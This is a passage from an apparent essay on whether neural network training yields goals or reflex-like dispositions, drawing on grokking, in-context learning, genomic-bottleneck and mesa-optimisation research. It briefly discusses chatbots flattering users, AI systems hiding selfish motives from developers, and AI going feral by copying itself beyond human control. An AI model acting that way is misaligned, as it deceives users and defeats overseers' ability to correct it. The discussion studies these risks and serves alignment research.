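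Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, show that weight decay encourages sharing in a much wider class of networks. In a layer that feeds several outputs, it favours neurons that contribute to every output over separate groups of neurons for each. The penalty on a neuron that contributes equally to several outputs is proportional to the square root of their number, so one neuron shared by 100 outputs incurs 10 units, while 100 separate neurons would incur 100. According to *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024), this doesn't depend on the tasks being similar. So we can't conclude from a shared neuron that two tasks have anything in common, let alone that the neuron represents an outcome they both serve.

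The toy network leaves out most of what a goal requires, such as the weights that predict where actions lead. If these added 100 to the sum of squares, the mixture would have a smaller sum than separate responses only with more than 121 contexts. Nobody knows the real figure for a robot. The calculation also identifies the arrangement with the smallest sum without showing that gradient descent would find it.

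### Noise, depth and computation

Each update uses only a small sample of the data, so the weights never settle completely. In the shared arrangement for 100 contexts, b is about 3.2 and each a is about 0.32. If every weight shifts randomly by the same small amount, a score on the shared route typically moves about three times as far as a score that depends on one direct weight, because b multiplies any error in a. This noise therefore favours the separate responses, the opposite of weight decay's effect.

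Sensor noise could favour a goal. If someone walks in front of the camera, a robot that responds only to a visible bin has nothing to respond to, while one that represents where the litter should go can keep driving. But if this happens during training, the two mechanisms behave differently, so the loss itself favours the robot that keeps going.

A network can also become more robust without changing its algorithm. Sager and Vilimelis Aceituno (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, taught networks modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. They varied the learning rule, including how training assigns credit to neurons and turns it into an update. Every rule that led to a general solution produced the same algorithm, but making the credit more equal between neurons raised the proportion of neurons involved from 60% to 99%. This made the networks more robust, but harder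 to compress and slower to transfer to new tasks.

A typical network saves no energy by using a short route, as an animal may by relying on a reflex, because it performs the same multiplications for every input, whichever route determines the answer. If the cleaning robot has a disposition that uses three units and a goal representation that uses three thousand, it computes all of them at every step. Weight decay doesn't always favour shorter routes either. To produce a score of 3 in a single context, a direct route needs one weight of 3, whose square is 9, while a chain can use two weights of √3, whose squares add up to 6.

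But the number of layers strictly limits how many steps a network can compute in sequence in one pass, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If simulating each move takes a layer, a robot with a five-layer network can't simulate ten moves one after another, no matter how much reward that would bring. A language model that writes out its reasoning can make a plan with more steps than it has layers, because it runs the whole network again for every word and can read what it has already written.

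Engineers can restore a disadvantage to long reasoning by penalising its length. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each word of reasoning subtracts 0.0005, so that 400 words subtract 0.2. On an unfamiliar problem, the reasoning might raise the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 90%, an expected gain of 0.5, which exceeds the penalty. On a familiar problem, it might raise the chance from 85% to 95%, a gain of only 0.1, so the model gets more reward by answering at once. A length penalty could therefore produce quick dispositions for familiar problems and explicit planning for the rest.

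### Memorising answers or learning to add

Researchers have studied competition between mechanisms most closely in networks that learn modular addition, where 100 + 20 gives 7 if the modulus is 113. These networks can memorise the answers in their training set or learn a general method that uses trigonometric functions. Some memorise first and start to answer new sums correctly only long after they reach perfect accuracy in training. Researchers call this delayed change grokking.

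*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a general circuit takes longer to learn than a memorising one but is more efficient. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one mechanism, and it is efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, whereas a general circuit needs no more because it already gives the right answer to new examples. Weight decay should therefore favour the general circuit above some critical amount of data and the memorising circuit below it.

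Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of memorising alone by training small networks on random answers, which leave nothing to generalise. The more examples these networks had to learn, the larger the weights they needed to produce the same scores. Networks that had learned the general method needed weights of the same size regardless of the number of examples.

The general method didn't always last. When Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned every sum and continued training them on a small subset, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero, even though the subset contained nothing new to learn. The fall came at the same amount of data whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted, because a stronger penalty affects both circuits. In 200 other runs with amounts of data near the critical point, at least six networks generalised only partly, and one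 answered 83% of new sums correctly.

However, grokking also happens without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues called the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspected that gradient descent has some other tendency that favours efficient circuits. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) found networks that learned general solutions to modular arithmetic without any weight decay, while their weights kept growing.

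Other evidence fits the idea that weights shrink as a network generalises. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 networks, 14 of which had a substantial delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the weights were smaller when the network generalised than when it had finished memorising, with a median ratio of 0.42. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that small weights may help a network find the general solution, or finding that solution may allow the weights to shrink. The paper argues that the size of the updates relative to the weights is what matters.

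Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by rescaling the weights after every update to keep their overall size fixed throughout training. The networks eventually generalised at every weight size tested, but the delay grew exponentially with the size of the weights. By the researchers' formula, weights 10% larger roughly double the delay. A single rescaling had little effect, because training soon restored the original size. The result was different in networks with normalisation layers, which most language models have. These layers largely separate the size of the weights from what the network computes.

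The experiment by Truong and colleagues shows that weights don't have to shrink for a network to generalise, but efficiency might still matter. If the total size of the weights is fixed, a more efficient circuit can produce larger scores and so reach a lower loss. A simple prediction from the toy network does seem doubtful, namely that we could tell from the size of a network's weights which mechanism it will end up with.

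The size of the network and the amount of reuse also affect whether memorising comes first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats memorising and generalising as processes with separate timescales. When networks trained on 40% of the possible sums, the delay between memorising and generalising first appeared at about 760,000 parameters. With 25% of the sums, there was less to memorise, and the delay appeared at about 107,000. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), networks learned to combine pairs of facts, and training included 18 combinations for each individual fact. With that much reuse, a network can start to generalise before it has finished learning its training examples, so there may be no long period of memorising. This fits Saxe's finding that connections on many routes learn faster.

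### Recalling an answer or finding it in the context

In modular addition, networks usually learn the general method second. Experiments with transformers, the networks behind most language models, have found the opposite order. A transformer can learn in context, working out an answer from examples in its current input without changing its weights, or it can recall an association that training has stored in the weights.

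Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, made a task that a network could solve either by in-context learning or by remembering labels from training. Each input contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could remember it instead. To test for in-context learning, the researchers assigned new labels at random, which made the remembered ones useless.

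In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while recall slowly improved and the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, while most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. In-context learning also faded in deeper and shallower networks, and when the researchers replaced the images with representations of words from the LLaMA language models.

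With a moderate penalty on squared weights, in-context learning lasted until the end of the runs and recall faded instead. Singh and colleagues concluded that in-context learning needs smaller weights than recall does, which fits the idea that the penalty favours a shared mechanism over 1,600 separate associations. Wider networks also kept in-context learning for longer. Extra width didn't consistently help when in-context learning was the only possible method, so the two mechanisms had probably been competing for limited room.

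*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) later found that the mechanism that takes over isn't pure recall. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on 12,800 classes of character and tested them with inputs that contained the correct label next to the wrong image. By the end of training, the networks chose the correct one of the two labels in the input 98.7% of the time. They had learned which label went with an image, but had almost no ability to recall that label unless it appeared in the input.

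This hybrid and in-context learning used nearly the same second layer, and the switch between them took place in the first, so the hybrid could help in-context learning form as well as compete with it. On data that only in-context learning could solve, networks learned very slowly unless the researchers gave them a second layer from a network that had already learned the hybrid. When networks first fully learned the hybrid on data that allowed nothing else, in-context learning never appeared, even after the researchers switched to data that allowed both. One-layer networks learned only the hybrid, as expected, because in-context learning of this kind needs one layer to link each label to its image and another to find the match.

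Singh and colleagues also found a way to make in-context learning last without a penalty. In the original task, the matching image in the input was a different drawing of the same character, which made the match harder to find. When they used the same drawing, in-context learning persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network either. So although both mechanisms had reached high accuracy in the original task, their training loss had probably differed.

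Speed and storage can each decide which mechanism training favours, depending on how varied the data are. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks to predict the next symbol in long sequences made up of ten different symbols. Each sequence came from one of a fixed set of random processes, in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next. A network could memorise the processes and recognise which one had produced the sequence, or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new processes.

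With fewer than about 94 processes, the networks memorised them and never learned the general method. With more than 94 but fewer than about 7,000, the networks learned the general method first, and memorising later replaced it. Memorising eventually gave a lower loss because a network that recognises a process can predict well after seeing less of the sequence. Above roughly 7,000, the general method seems to last indefinitely, apparently because the network can't store and retrieve that many processes. The 7,000 figure is an estimate based on how long the replacement took with fewer processes.

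If the lower threshold depends on which mechanism forms faster, slowing the general method should raise it. When Gibson and colleagues reduced the updates to one part of the general circuit, leaving its design unchanged, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by telling the network which process it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. They also trained 64 networks on 94 processes, varying only the random seed. Some soon learned the general method and others still hadn't after 50,000 steps, so even knowing the training data completely may not be enough to predict which mechanism a network will learn.

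*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such changes as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. A network that memorises many tasks fits them slightly better but is more complex. Early in training, simplicity counts for more, so a general strategy can come first. Later, the better fit counts for more and memorising takes over. Their formula, which has three adjustable numbers and doesn't use the network's weights, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly in three kinds of task. It also predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks.

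A change in behaviour isn't enough to show that two circuits are competing. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) found that in-context learning also faded in models with fixed features, which can't develop circuits. The evidence for competing circuits comes from experiments that examined or altered the networks' internal parts, such as those by Singh and Gibson.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the design of the network also affects the result. In-context learning again rose early and then declined. It did better in networks that started shallow and gained layers during training, and in networks that passed information through the same layers repeatedly, although the repeated layers could weaken recall.

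Similar changes occur when developers train an existing language model further. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, produced both in-context learning and recall in a large language model by varying its training prompts. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that in-context learning faded quickly if the examples in each training prompt were random. If the examples resembled the question, in-context learning lasted, but the model was more likely to copy their labels. Selecting contrasting examples preserved in-context learning while recall improved.

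### How far these results apply to goals

None of these networks had an outcome to bring about. A network that has learned to add has only a disposition, however general, because it responds to two numbers with their sum and its answer doesn't affect which numbers come next. Similarly, a cleaning robot that drives to any bin it sees, in any building, has generalised very well without representing the outcome of litter being in the bin. So the replacement of a memorising circuit by a general one doesn't show that a goal would replace dispositions.

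In-context learning is a closer parallel because the network uses its current input, as the goal robot uses the bin's current position. But the network could be following a fixed rule, such as "find the matching image and copy its label". It doesn't predict what would happen if it gave a different answer.

The results are more useful as evidence about the influences themselves. A penalty on weights works the same way whether the weights represent sums or bins, and a robot with limited storage can't keep a separate response for every room. So if a robot's training included many more rooms, we should expect training to favour separate responses less. The thresholds, such as 94 and 7,000 processes, depend on the task and the small networks that learned it, so we can't use them to estimate how many rooms a robot would need.

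It may also be better to compare a goal with a compact rule than with separate responses. The robot could learn to "follow the wall until a bin comes into view", which works in thousands of rooms and needs no model of the world. Weight decay and the greater speed of shared routes would favour this rule over a long list of responses, but they might also favour it over a goal. A goal would have an advantage only in rooms where the rule fails, and there the two would no longer behave alike.

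Most of these experiments also gave the network correct answers to learn from, whereas a robot often has only rewards. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) trained the same kind of network on one decision task, using either correct answers or reinforcement learning. The two methods produced different internal mechanisms, and the size of the difference depended strongly on the network's initial weights.

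## Where gradient descent and natural selection differ

Many predictions about the goals of AI systems start from evolution, which gave animals a mixture of reflexes, habits and desires. Gradient training might not produce a similar mixture, because weight penalties, shared connections and the other influences on a network either don't act on animals or act on them differently. Sober and Wilson's criteria of availability, reliability and efficiency all have some equivalent in training, but none carries over unchanged.

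### Changing a genome or changing the weights

A gradient update directly alters the weights that produce behaviour, whereas a mutation alters a genome, which guides the growth of the brain that produces behaviour. Zador (2019) explains in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that a genome contains rules for wiring a brain rather than behaviours or representations. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. A mutation in such a rule changes connections throughout the brain, while a gradient update can strengthen one connection far more than any other, such as the one between a robot's bin detector and its wheels.

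Training can therefore correct one response in one situation, which natural selection can rarely do. This makes a long list of separate dispositions easier to build. But training can adjust a goal representation just as precisely once the network has one, so this difference alone doesn't favour either mechanism. The difference also doesn't prevent networks from having representations. Some philosophers think that a state can represent something only if a process of selection produced it, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is such a process.

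### How new mechanisms arise

Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and selection keeps the useful ones. Gradient descent calculates in advance which small changes would help. In a network with n parameters, half of all random steps go the wrong way, and a random step typically moves only about 1/√n as far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same length (a thousandth as far if n is a million).

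However, the calculation covers only very small changes to the current weights. If both weights on the toy network's goal route are zero, gradient descent leaves them there, whereas a mutation that happened to raise both would create the route at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related point in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They note that natural selection sometimes finds deeper tricks because it tries different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a fixed design.

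Availability therefore still matters in training, but it depends on the starting weights. A mechanism is available if a series of small improvements leads from those weights to it.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the site, argues that simple drives are favoured because they are more readily available. A squirrel could store nuts because it understood that winter was coming and wanted to live to reproduce. But its ancestors had to survive the winter before any had a brain capable of such a plan, so selection produced an instinct to hoard. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, and ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, gradient descent also takes whichever mechanism most easily produces useful behaviour straight away. They suggest that this is why chatbots flatter people. The chatbots seem to have something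 like an impulse to flatter, rather than a desire to help that leads them to give praise when it would help.

The comparison with squirrels suits a robot that starts from random weights better than it suits a language model. No squirrel's genome contains the concept of reproductive success, but a pretrained model can explain that concept and can often describe what its developers want from it. We don't know whether further training connects these concepts to the model's actions. A model could explain kindness well and still act on a simpler tendency. Flattery is also inconclusive evidence, because it could come from either a disposition to praise people or a goal of winning their approval.

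### How much each process can store

The human genome has roughly 3 billion bases, each one of four letters, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador calculated the space needed to list the brain's connections one by one. With 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, naming the neuron at the end of a connection takes about 37 bits, and the brain has some 10<sup>14</sup> connections. The full list would need about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

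The worm *C. elegans* does not have this problem, because its genome could easily hold a list of every connection between its 302 neurons. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for the worm. The table compares both animals with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, assuming 16 bits for each weight.

| | Storage available | Needed to list every connection |
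|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits of DNA | 9 × 10<sup>4</sup> bits |
| Human | 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits of DNA | 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits of weights | 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits |

Training sets the model's weights directly, so it has about a thousand times as much space to work with as human evolution had.

Yudkowsky and Soares base an argument about motives on this difference. Our ancestors did better if other people saw them as good friends. Someone could achieve this by pretending, but a convincing pretender has to know what to say in many situations and when a lie is safe, and a handful of genes can't encode all that. Genes that make people really care about their friends are a much simpler way to get nearly the same behaviour. People also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when lying would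 benefit them. Gradient descent has room for huge numbers of conversational patterns, so a model could learn to talk like a friend without caring about anyone.

They combine this with a limit on depth. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four operations in each, so it performs at most about 500 steps in sequence for each word or piece of a word. Their "wild guess" was that a 2024 model is an enormous collection of fairly shallow memorised patterns that overlap and work together, along with some deeper structures. By August 2025 they found newer models less shallow. The limit also applies only to one pass through the network, so a model that writes 1,000 words of reasoning can perform about half a million steps in sequence.

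Only one of the premises about friendship, the difference in storage, rests on measurement. Nobody has measured whether a sincere friend takes fewer genes to build than a convincing fake. A small genome isn't enough to produce friendship, since lions also have one and routinely kill other lions' cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares cite lions too, as evidence that even evolution rarely produces motives like ours.

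The bottleneck also limits only what an animal inherits. An adult brain has 10<sup>14</sup> connections to store what it learns, so people have plenty of room to learn in detail when and how to lie, yet many of them keep caring about their friends. The small genome might explain why people start out liking others, but something else must explain why they don't stop.

More storage also makes separate patterns possible without making them more likely. In the earlier example of an animal with 50 situations and 4 needs, reflexes took 200 entries and desires took 154. If a genome had room for only 160 entries, only desires would fit. Both would fit in a network with room for 160,000, and the result would depend on which one training reaches first and which needs smaller weights. Saxe and colleagues found that networks often learn shared routes first. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent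 has some bias towards simple solutions but think it is much weaker than natural selection's. That is an empirical claim, and nobody has measured the two biases on the same scale.

### Training through an artificial bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues built a bottleneck to test its effects. They used a small network as a "genome" that generates the weights of a larger one. They trained the large network, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, restarted the large network from this imperfect copy, and repeated the cycle. Both networks learned by gradient descent, so the experiment changed storage but not the other things that distinguish evolution from training.

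A genome of about 2,000 parameters generated a network of 636,000 parameters that recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. The compressed solutions were sometimes more general. A network learning from photographs of house numbers learned faster with first layers taken from a network for photographs of objects if those layers had come through the bottleneck. But a genome for handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes.

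The experiment most relevant to equally rewarded mechanisms used a simulated cheetah that earned reward for moving forwards. After ordinary training, it typically tumbled along on its head or slid on its back, which often earned about as much reward as running. With a genome about a fifth the size of the full network, it learned only to run normally. When the researchers then increased gravity by 50%, both versions did badly at first, but the one with the small genome recovered much faster because the other had to unlearn tumbling and sliding.

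This is good evidence that limited storage can change which of several equally rewarded behaviours a network learns. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) similarly found that a bottleneck produced far more compressed solutions that performed as well as directly trained ones. But running normally and sliding on one's back are both dispositions, and neither experiment tested whether a compressed network is more likely to represent an outcome.

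Zador points out that genomes could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human. He suggests that a small genome may therefore be useful in itself. This evidence is weak because much DNA is repetitive and may have nothing to do with the brain. But if a small genome is useful, engineers could get the same benefit by adding a bottleneck, and the difference in storage between evolution and training would be a design choice.

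### What a mechanism costs

Efficiency is the criterion that differs most between natural selection and gradient descent. Selection can favour a mechanism because it uses less energy, but in a typical network energy use doesn't favour one mechanism over another. The nearest equivalent in training is a penalty on large weights, which can favour duplicate mechanisms. Stich doubted that parents would have two motives for the same care, because the second would use resources and add little. Under a penalty on squared weights, however, a single connection of weight 1 has a penalty of 1, while two connections of weight 0.5 can produce the same score with a total penalty of 0.5. If a network already has both a goal and a disposition that lead to the bin, training may keep both, where selection would have removed one to save energy.

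Reliability still matters, but only for failures that happen in training, and only to the extent that they reduce reward. Suppose a mechanism fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the failure kills a young animal, there is some selection pressure for a backup. If the failure means that the cleaning robot misses one piece of litter worth a reward of 1, average reward falls by 0.0001, and training will hardly change the mechanism. If the failure is a collision with a person, which the engineers penalise by 1,000, average reward falls by 0.1. So Sober and Wilson's argument that a direct desire has fewer links that can break applies to a network only if the links do break in training and this reduces reward.

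Failure also affects the two processes differently. *The Resource Frame* (2026) notes that an organism that dies young affects later generations only by its absence, while a network's failed attempts still provide a direction for gradient descent. The robot can drop a thousand packets and learn from each of them. An animal's ancestors all avoided fatal mistakes long enough to reproduce. Selection is therefore more likely to favour mechanisms that work first time, as a represented outcome can.

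### Who sets the standard

Engineers choose the data and rewards that shape a network, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would favour in our ancestors. *The Resource Frame* therefore compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Breeders selected dogs for work and companionship and cattle for docility, and much less for their ability to survive in the wild. Training likewise doesn't reward a network for keeping itself in existence. The essay predicts that AI systems will have no basic drive to survive by default, though it acknowledges that language models learn goal-directed patterns, including survival-oriented ones, from text about people.

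Comparing gradient descent with breeding turns Yudkowsky and Soares's facts into an argument for optimism. A dog breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and then accept the dog's other traits too. Gradient descent adjusts every weight, for every example, towards a standard people have chosen. If breeders could produce affectionate dogs with cruder methods, engineers should find it easier to give a network the motives they intend.

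The argument is sound for behaviour, but precise updates don't ensure the intended motive. In the toy network, equally precise updates mostly strengthened either the disposition or the goal route, depending on the starting weights. So the optimistic conclusion depends on whether the intended motive is already active in the network when it earns reward. Researchers would have to examine the network's internals to find out.

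Breeders face a similar limit. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". If a breeder keeps only the dogs that never bite, some of them may like people and others may be afraid of being hit. The two kinds could behave very differently with a stranger smaller than they are.

Critics of the evolution analogy also question its best-known example, contraception. Natural selection has never had a single, constant target. It favoured dark moths when soot blackened English cities, and light ones again when the air cleared. In humans it favoured many things, including enjoying sex, wanting children and looking after them, and most people still do all three. On this view, people kept the desires that selection actually favoured, and a network trained towards one fixed standard should be even more likely to keep the intended desire.

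Parental love is good evidence that selection can install a lasting desire for something it consistently favoured. But the same desires now lead to far fewer descendants than they once would have, which is what worries people who use the analogy. The standard in AI training isn't always constant or well chosen either. A program that learns a game by playing against itself faces an opponent that keeps changing, and human raters reward answers that seem helpful but may not be.

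### Does competition make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among developers will amount to natural selection between whole AI systems, and that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. But dog breeding also meets these conditions, and it has often produced meek and obedient animals.

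Boudry and Friederich therefore ask how Darwinian a process is, using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest Darwinian cases, variation is small and undirected, traits pass from parents to offspring, and nobody plans the selection. In AI development, engineers instead make large, deliberate changes, copy ideas from rival systems, and decide which models to release. Boudry and Friederich consider this last difference, guided selection, the most important.

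They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they warn that a domesticated population can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems went feral, copying themselves and competing for resources without human control.

One objection is that an intelligent system could work out what its developers select for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hides selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection doesn't explain how selection would produce that trait. The reply is fair, but selfishness needn't come from selection. A model could pick up selfish motives from human text, or it could seek to survive as a means to some other goal, a possibility Boudry and Friederich set aside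 as a different argument. If either happened, developers who select by behaviour might fail to remove the motive.

We can infer little from these conclusions about what happens inside a single training run, because a company choosing between two finished models doesn't adjust their weights. The company may keep a well-behaved model whether that model relies on goals or dispositions.

### A learner inside a learner

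Evolution produced brains that learn, and much of what an animal does comes from that learning. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope points out that the animals of a single generation together take many billions of learning steps. Most of what they learn is lost when they die, except what others copy, and selection then slightly changes the mix of genes. In ordinary network training, by contrast, each update changes the same weights that produce the behaviour.

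Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes a different mapping between biology and AI development in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Evolution corresponds to the engineers, the genome to the code they write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained agent.

If Byrnes is right, the best biological evidence about training comes from animals that learn from reward. The devaluation tests on rats suggest that a single learning process can produce both goals and habits. The comparison is imperfect, though, because animals keep learning while they work on a problem, whereas most language models' weights stay fixed after training.

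An article in the magazine *Asterisk* describes Byrnes's theory of how evolution controls what a brain learns. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world and makes plans. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and supplies rewards. Rewards for survival or reproduction alone would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and company.

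The steering subsystem can't contain concepts such as "colleague", yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a colleague they admire. Byrnes proposes that some circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. At first, a baby laughs when something is slightly alarming but safe, such as tickling. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter, and can later respond to a joke. An inborn reaction thus becomes attached to a learned concept, and the person can come to want things that genes don't describe.

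There is some evidence for the general division. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory predicts the most inherited detail. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the song the bird is copying, so the reward depends on a memory as well as the outside world. The *Asterisk* article acknowledges that the details of the theory are far from confirmed.

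Evolution built rewards into the brain partly because genes can't supply local information, such as where food is today. Engineers often don't face this problem. If a robot's training covers everything it will need to know, its weights can store the right responses and the reward can stay in the training software. The biological argument for inner goals is stronger for systems that have to learn after training or that face situations training didn't cover.

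Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers future AI systems that keep learning in this brain-like way. One process would update the system's beliefs and another its desires, to match the reward. If the second process runs for too long, the desires come to fit the reward's errors as well. If it stops too early, the desires may fit the reward only roughly and extend to new situations in strange ways.

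Byrnes thinks human compassion partly avoids this problem because the brain updates it only at certain times. An inborn detector for faces, voices and touch signals when another person is actually present, and people learn what others feel then. At other times, they use what they learned without revising it. So people don't gradually lose their compassion by thinking about distant strangers whose suffering never affects them.

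The same method could work for the cleaning robot. Suppose its bin sensor sometimes breaks and counts litter dropped on the floor. If the robot keeps learning from the broken sensor, it will learn to drop litter on the floor. If the engineers stop the updates whenever the sensor fails a test, the robot can keep working from what it learned before. This would protect a disposition as well as a goal, but it requires a test that reliably detects the fault.

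### The same picture from two searches

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that behave identically but were found by different kinds of search. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position and outputting its colour, so running it on every pixel shows its entire behaviour. Plotting a single unit's output at every pixel also gives a picture of what that unit computes.

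The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more of 15 images as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next generation by varying the networks that generated them. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture. One line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into an ordinary layered form, then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures were effectively identical.

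The two networks were very different inside. In the evolved one, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained one, no layer before the output was symmetrical, so the network seemed to draw the two halves separately. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the picture without any clear pattern. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of organisation fractured, because the network represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because the pieces interfere with one another.

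The researchers found the same contrast in two other pictures and with a more standard type of unit. They also checked whether their way of dividing up the trained network's activity was hiding its order, but changes in random directions still produced disorder. The evidence that different mechanisms produce the two skulls is therefore strong, at least for these small networks.

People guided the Picbreeder search, so its result does not by itself show that evolution finds shared structure while gradient descent finds a patchwork. People tend to like symmetry, and the skull's ancestors were symmetrical, and then face-like, long before they looked like skulls. Later networks inherited these features. People also chose among randomly altered copies, so a network whose altered copies drew attractive pictures was more likely to have descendants. The network trained by gradient descent was rewarded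 only for reproducing the finished skull, not for what it would draw if someone changed a weight.

An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley helps separate these explanations. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm without human visitors and gave it existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues infer that the open-ended search may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. This evidence is only suggestive, because a large network isn't necessarily a fractured one.

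Even a network that represents symmetry once has no outcome to bring about, so the skulls don't show whether training produces goals. They show that two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still differ greatly in how much each reuses the same internal structure. The trained network also had only one skull to learn from. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it might be easier for a network trained to draw many skulls to represent symmetry once than to learn every half separately, but they haven't tested this.

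## Whether varied tasks push a network towards goals

A well-known argument about goals follows the same reasoning as Kumar's suggestion about training on many skulls. It has three premises:

1. Developers train advanced AI systems on very varied tasks.
2. A system that represents outcomes and works out how to reach them can cover varied tasks more compactly than one that stores a response for every situation.
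3. Training favours compact solutions.

If these three premises are true, training on enough tasks should tend to produce goals. The first clearly holds for current language models, whose training covers mathematics, programming, conversation and much else. The other two are harder to establish, and even if they hold, we would still need to know which goals training produces.

### Searching for answers or storing them

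*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its best-known form. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and the network it produces may simply apply the results of that search. But the network could also do its own searching, which would make it a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser has a goal representation, because its objective determines which actions it selects. This definition is narrower than Ward's criterion, since a system could use a represented outcome without comparing alternative plans.

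The work of finding good behaviour can happen in advance, when training tunes the network's responses, or on the spot, when the network searches. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, each of which halves the number of policies still under consideration. Suppose that training can do P bits of work, and that there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Building a network that can do x bits of searching on the spot takes f(x) bits. Training has to divide its remaining work among all N situations, but the network can apply its whole search to the situation it is in. The best amount of searching is the x that maximises

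(P − f(x)) / N + x

To take made-up figures, suppose that training can do 1,000 bits of work, and that a search procedure takes 600 of them to build and contributes 20 bits whenever the network uses it. The work that goes into each situation is then:

| Kinds of situation | Tuned responses only | Search and tuned responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.4 |

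Hubinger and colleagues admit that this toy model makes many questionable assumptions. One is that the situations have nothing in common, whereas the cleaning robot's wall-following rule covers many rooms. If 1,000 rooms fall into 20 groups that each need only one rule, then N is 20 and tuned responses do better, with 50 bits against 40 for search. So having many situations favours search only if they need many different rules.

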